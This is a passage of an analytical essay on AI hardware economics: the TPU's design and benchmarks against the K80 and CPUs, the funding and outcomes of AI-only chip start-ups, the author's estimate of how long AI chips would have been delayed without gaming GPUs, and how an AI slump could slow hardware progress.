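The main part of the chip was a grid of 256 by 256 small units, each of which could multiply and add 8-bit numbers. At 700 million clock ticks per second, this gave

65,536 × 700 million × 2 = about 92 trillion calculations per second

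Each number moved through the grid from one unit to the next, which saved energy because the chip didn't have to fetch it from memory each time. The idea was old, and Jouppi and colleagues cite a 1991 paper on Siemens' SYNAPSE-1 among their sources.

Google compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80, a data-centre GPU of the same 28 nm process generation. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* reports that on six programs that made up 95% of the TPU's work, the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as an Intel CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two GPU chips. Part of the difference came from the need to answer users quickly. GPUs work best on large batches, but one of the programs had to answer within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the K80 ran at 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU at 80%.

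The comparison favours the TPU. Google's engineers were testing their own product, and the CPU and GPU used longer numbers than the TPU. When the engineers rewrote one network to use 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. To save power, they also left off the K80 GPU's faster mode, which would have made one network run 1.4 times as fast. If all six programs had sped up by these factors on the CPU and GPU, the TPU would still have been about 8 times as fast as the CPU and 11 times as fast as the GPU.

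Google did not publish the chip's design cost, but ETNews put the cost of a typical 28 nm design at about $40 million, which was small compared with the cost of doubling Google's data centres. By 2015, one company therefore had enough AI work to justify paying for a custom chip without sales to gamers.

The TPU depended on other industries. Gaming cards already used 28 nm processes like the TPU's, so other buyers had paid to get them working. The TPU plugged into existing servers and used the ordinary memory found in PCs. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the TPU would have run roughly three times as fast with the K80's graphics memory, a type developed for gaming cards.

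Google also needed useful neural networks to run on the TPU. In its slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google credits training on GPUs with making deep networks popular. Without GPUs, researchers might not have had such networks by 2013. If they had, Google would have had even more reason to build the TPU, because its only alternative would have been CPUs.

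### AI-only start-ups

After 2012, investors began to back companies that designed chips only for AI. The histories of Nervana, Graphcore and Cerebras show how much money investors were willing to risk.

| Company | Money raised | Sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana | $24.4 million by 2016 | – | Intel bought it for a reported $408 million, then dropped its chips |
| Graphcore | about $700 million | $2.7 million in 2022 | SoftBank bought it for a reported $600 million |
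| Cerebras | about $720 million by late 2021 | $24.6 million in 2022, $510 million in 2025 | sold shares to the public in 2026 |

Intel was willing to pay for AI-only chips, and bought two companies that designed them. Nervana's investors made nearly 17 times their money when Intel bought the company in 2016, according to TWIML AI's *Intel Buys Nervana Systems to Break NVIDIA's Hold on Deep Learning Hardware*. Intel spent more than three years developing Nervana's chips, then bought Habana Labs in December 2019. It soon dropped Nervana's designs in favor of Habana's so that its engineers could work on a single line of hardware and software, CRN's *Intel Axes Nervana AI Chips In Favor Of Habana Labs* reported. An analyst quoted by Data Center Dynamics said Intel's engineers and large customers had found the new Nervana chips too weak.

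Graphcore lost $205 million before tax in 2022 on sales of $2.7 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It had failed to win contracts with cloud companies, and US export rules forced it out of China (Computing, *SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*). SoftBank reportedly bought the company for less than investors had put in.

Cerebras stayed in business until the market was large enough. Access IPOs lists funding rounds of $27 million in 2016, rising to $250 million in 2021. Two later rounds, in September 2025 and February 2026, raised another $2.1 billion, according to Sacra. Its sales rose about twentyfold between 2022 and 2025, but it still lost $75.7 million in 2025, excluding stock-based pay and changes in the value of a financial contract, according to its *Prospectus Summary*. Its IPO in May 2026 raised $5.5 billion and left it with a market value of $67 billion (Bloomberg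 Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026)). In August, Cerebras expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for the year and had $25.4 billion of contracted work still to deliver, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems Q2 2026* (2026).

In 2022 the AI-only companies Graphcore and Cerebras together sold $27.3 million of products and services, less than 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in almost the same twelve months. They may have been unable to compete without the software and experience that Nvidia had built up while selling to gamers. But in a world without gaming GPUs they would not have had to compete with Nvidia, so their weak sales are poor evidence of how long AI buyers would have waited.

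The start-ups' funding is more useful evidence. Investors put more than $1.4 billion into the three companies before any of them had large sales, so an AI-only company could fund its research before its revenue covered it. But these investors could see that Nvidia was already selling AI chips, which made the risk look smaller.

### The delay without gamers (author's calculation)

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much later AI buyers would have had a chip comparable to the V100, the 2017 GPU that was Nvidia's first with matrix units for neural networks. The estimate is the author's own calculation, not a published finding. Without gamers, a company selling only to AI buyers would have had to earn enough to develop such a chip.

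Experts cited by Reuters put the cost of developing a chip and its software at up to $1 billion. At that cost, a company that released a new chip every one or two years would spend $500 million to $1 billion a year. The calculation also uses a higher figure of $2 billion, which is more than Nvidia spent on all its R&D in fiscal 2018.

The comparison uses Nvidia's yearly gross profit from data centres as income. Not all of that profit would have been available for research, because some of it came from scientists and office workers, and a company also has to pay its sales staff and administrators. The table gives the first calendar year in which all, half or a quarter of the gross profit would have covered the cost of the research.

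| R&D needed per year | All of the gross profit | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| $1 billion | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| $2 billion | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 |

The middle case gives 2020, three years after the V100. Nvidia's data-centre revenue hardly grew in 2019 and then more than doubled, so most combinations give the same year. Some of the increase came from buying Mellanox, and excluding it would make a few of the dates about a year later.

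If investors had paid for the design in advance, as they did at Cerebras, buyers would have had the chip by about 2020. They would have waited longer if the company had started designing only once it had the income. Google took 15 months to develop a fairly simple chip, and Hooker cites an estimate of two to three years for a typical one. That makes the delay in the middle case three to six years.

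This still assumes that AI revenue would have grown on the same dates. Without cheap GPUs, the 2012 results might have come later, and the revenue with them. If *g* is the GPU's advantage in speed per dollar, *k* is how many times more money researchers would have spent without it, and *T* is the time in which computing per dollar doubles, then

extra delay = *T* × log₂(*g*/*k*)

At 2010 list prices, *g* was 33 for the GTX 580 compared with a Xeon processor. If *T* is two years, the researchers would have had to wait ten years with only the $1,000 or so that AlexNet's two cards cost. With $10,000 they would have had to wait about three and a half years, and with $33,000 they would not have had to wait.

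A university laboratory could probably have paid $10,000, and Google had already used 16,000 CPU cores for one experiment. But researchers usually train many networks before one works well, and each attempt would have cost more. An extra delay of up to three and a half years therefore seems reasonable. Adding this to the middle case gives a total delay of roughly three to nine years. The total ranges from no delay under the most favourable assumptions to 18 years under the least favourable.

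The lower half of the three-to-nine-year range is more plausible. Google had its own chip for running neural networks two years before the V100, and the company didn't need revenue from selling chips. Phone makers would still have paid for new manufacturing processes, and supercomputing centres would still have wanted parallel chips. The estimate also leaves out other companies that might have supplied the hardware instead. In the 1990s, signal-processing chips made for other products did better than chips designed for neural networks because they had more buyers and more software.

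Evidence from medicine suggests that research can respond strongly to market size. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the changing ages of the American population to estimate how many people would need each kind of drug. This let them separate the effect of demand from that of scientific progress. As the baby boomers aged, the markets for some drugs grew and others shrank. A 1% larger market attracted about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

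If chip companies responded in the same way, the tiny AI market before 2012 would have attracted almost no new designers, and the growing market after that would have drawn them in very quickly. But drug companies can predict an ageing population decades ahead, while few chip companies foresaw AlexNet. The finding also comes from modest changes in existing markets, so it can't be used to estimate the response when a market grows a hundredfold from almost nothing.

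### Did gaming hardware steer AI the wrong way?

Cheap GPUs may also have had drawbacks. If researchers chose methods because they ran well on gaming cards, they could have neglected better methods, and designers could have put off building better chips.

Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition method meant to deal better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. The network compares what different groups of artificial neurons have detected and sends information to the groups that agree. This runs reasonably well on a CPU but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because much of it is not ordinary matrix multiplication. Hooker also mentions pruning, which removes individual weights that a network hardly needs. Pruning may not make the network faster on a GPU that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time, because the removed weights are scattered through the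 blocks.

Both examples count against AI-only chips as well as gaming hardware. Google designed the TPU for its own networks and chose a large matrix multiplier. It left out support for networks with many zero weights because the schedule was tight. SYNAPSE-1 was also a matrix multiplier, years before anyone trained a network on a gaming card. Back-propagation in a layered network consists mostly of matrix arithmetic, so designers had good reason to build matrix multipliers even without gaming.

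Hardware paid for by AI researchers could also lock them into a poor approach. Several machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were designed for programs that reason with logical rules, the main approach to AI at the time. One, called SPACE, had 170,000 tiny processors to speed up the logic languages Prolog and LISP. According to Cadence, Krste Asanović, who worked on SPACE and later on the T0, recalled that programs ran over 100 times faster if they bypassed those languages.

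The case that GPUs delayed better chips is stronger for running networks than for training them. A 28 nm chip could run Google's networks around ten times as fast as a GPU made on a similar process, and such processes were available before Google began designing its chip. Companies that ran networks on GPUs were therefore paying for poorly suited hardware. For training, Google's second TPU had only about a twofold cost advantage over the V100 GPU.

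Nobody can check how well the neglected methods would have done with equal effort and suitable hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to model. Neural networks have since achieved so much that one of those methods would have had to be very good for gaming cards to have set AI back overall.

### Forecasting when AI pays the bill

Neural networks went out of fashion in the 1990s, but gamers and PC buyers kept paying for faster chips. Researchers who tried large networks again in 2009 could use hardware that had improved for years without them. Forecasts that extrapolate historical trends in computing per dollar include those years, when hardware progress did not depend on AI.

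AI now brings in most of the money, so a slump in AI would also reduce spending on hardware development. Many forecasts estimate how much computing AI developers will have by multiplying expected spending by expected computing per dollar. Suppose disappointing spending and slow hardware progress each have a 20% chance of happening. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4%. If the same slump causes both, the chance could be as high as 20%.

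Nvidia could keep funding chip design through a severe slump. Its data-centre revenue could fall by almost 90% from its level in the quarter to October 2026 and, at the same gross margin, still cover all the company's operating expenses, including research. At the 56% gross margin of fiscal 2016, revenue could fall by 85%. Nvidia might still choose to cut research to protect its profits.

Chip factories are more exposed to a fall in AI demand. If TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing halved from its level in the third quarter of 2026, its phone revenue would have to grow to 2.6 times its current level to make up the loss. Gaming could replace even less of Nvidia's lost revenue. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue halved, its sales of everything else, including chips for PCs, consoles and cars, would have to grow more than sevenfold.

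Factories take years to build, so a slump in 2027 would have little effect on the chips available that year, but it could delay the manufacturing processes and factories that companies expect to use around 2030. A trend could therefore appear to continue for two or three years after its funding had gone.

Prices might fall during the slump. If Nvidia's margin returned from 75% to 56%, a chip with the same manufacturing cost would sell for 43% less. Failed AI companies would also sell their used hardware, as miners did. Buyers could get more computing per dollar for a while, even as work on later generations of chips slowed.

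Hardware progress also depends on AI revenue. If that revenue keeps growing, it can support more chip designers and factories than gamers ever did, and hardware could improve faster than the old trend. A forecaster who expects AI revenue to level off should also expect hardware progress to slow a few years later.
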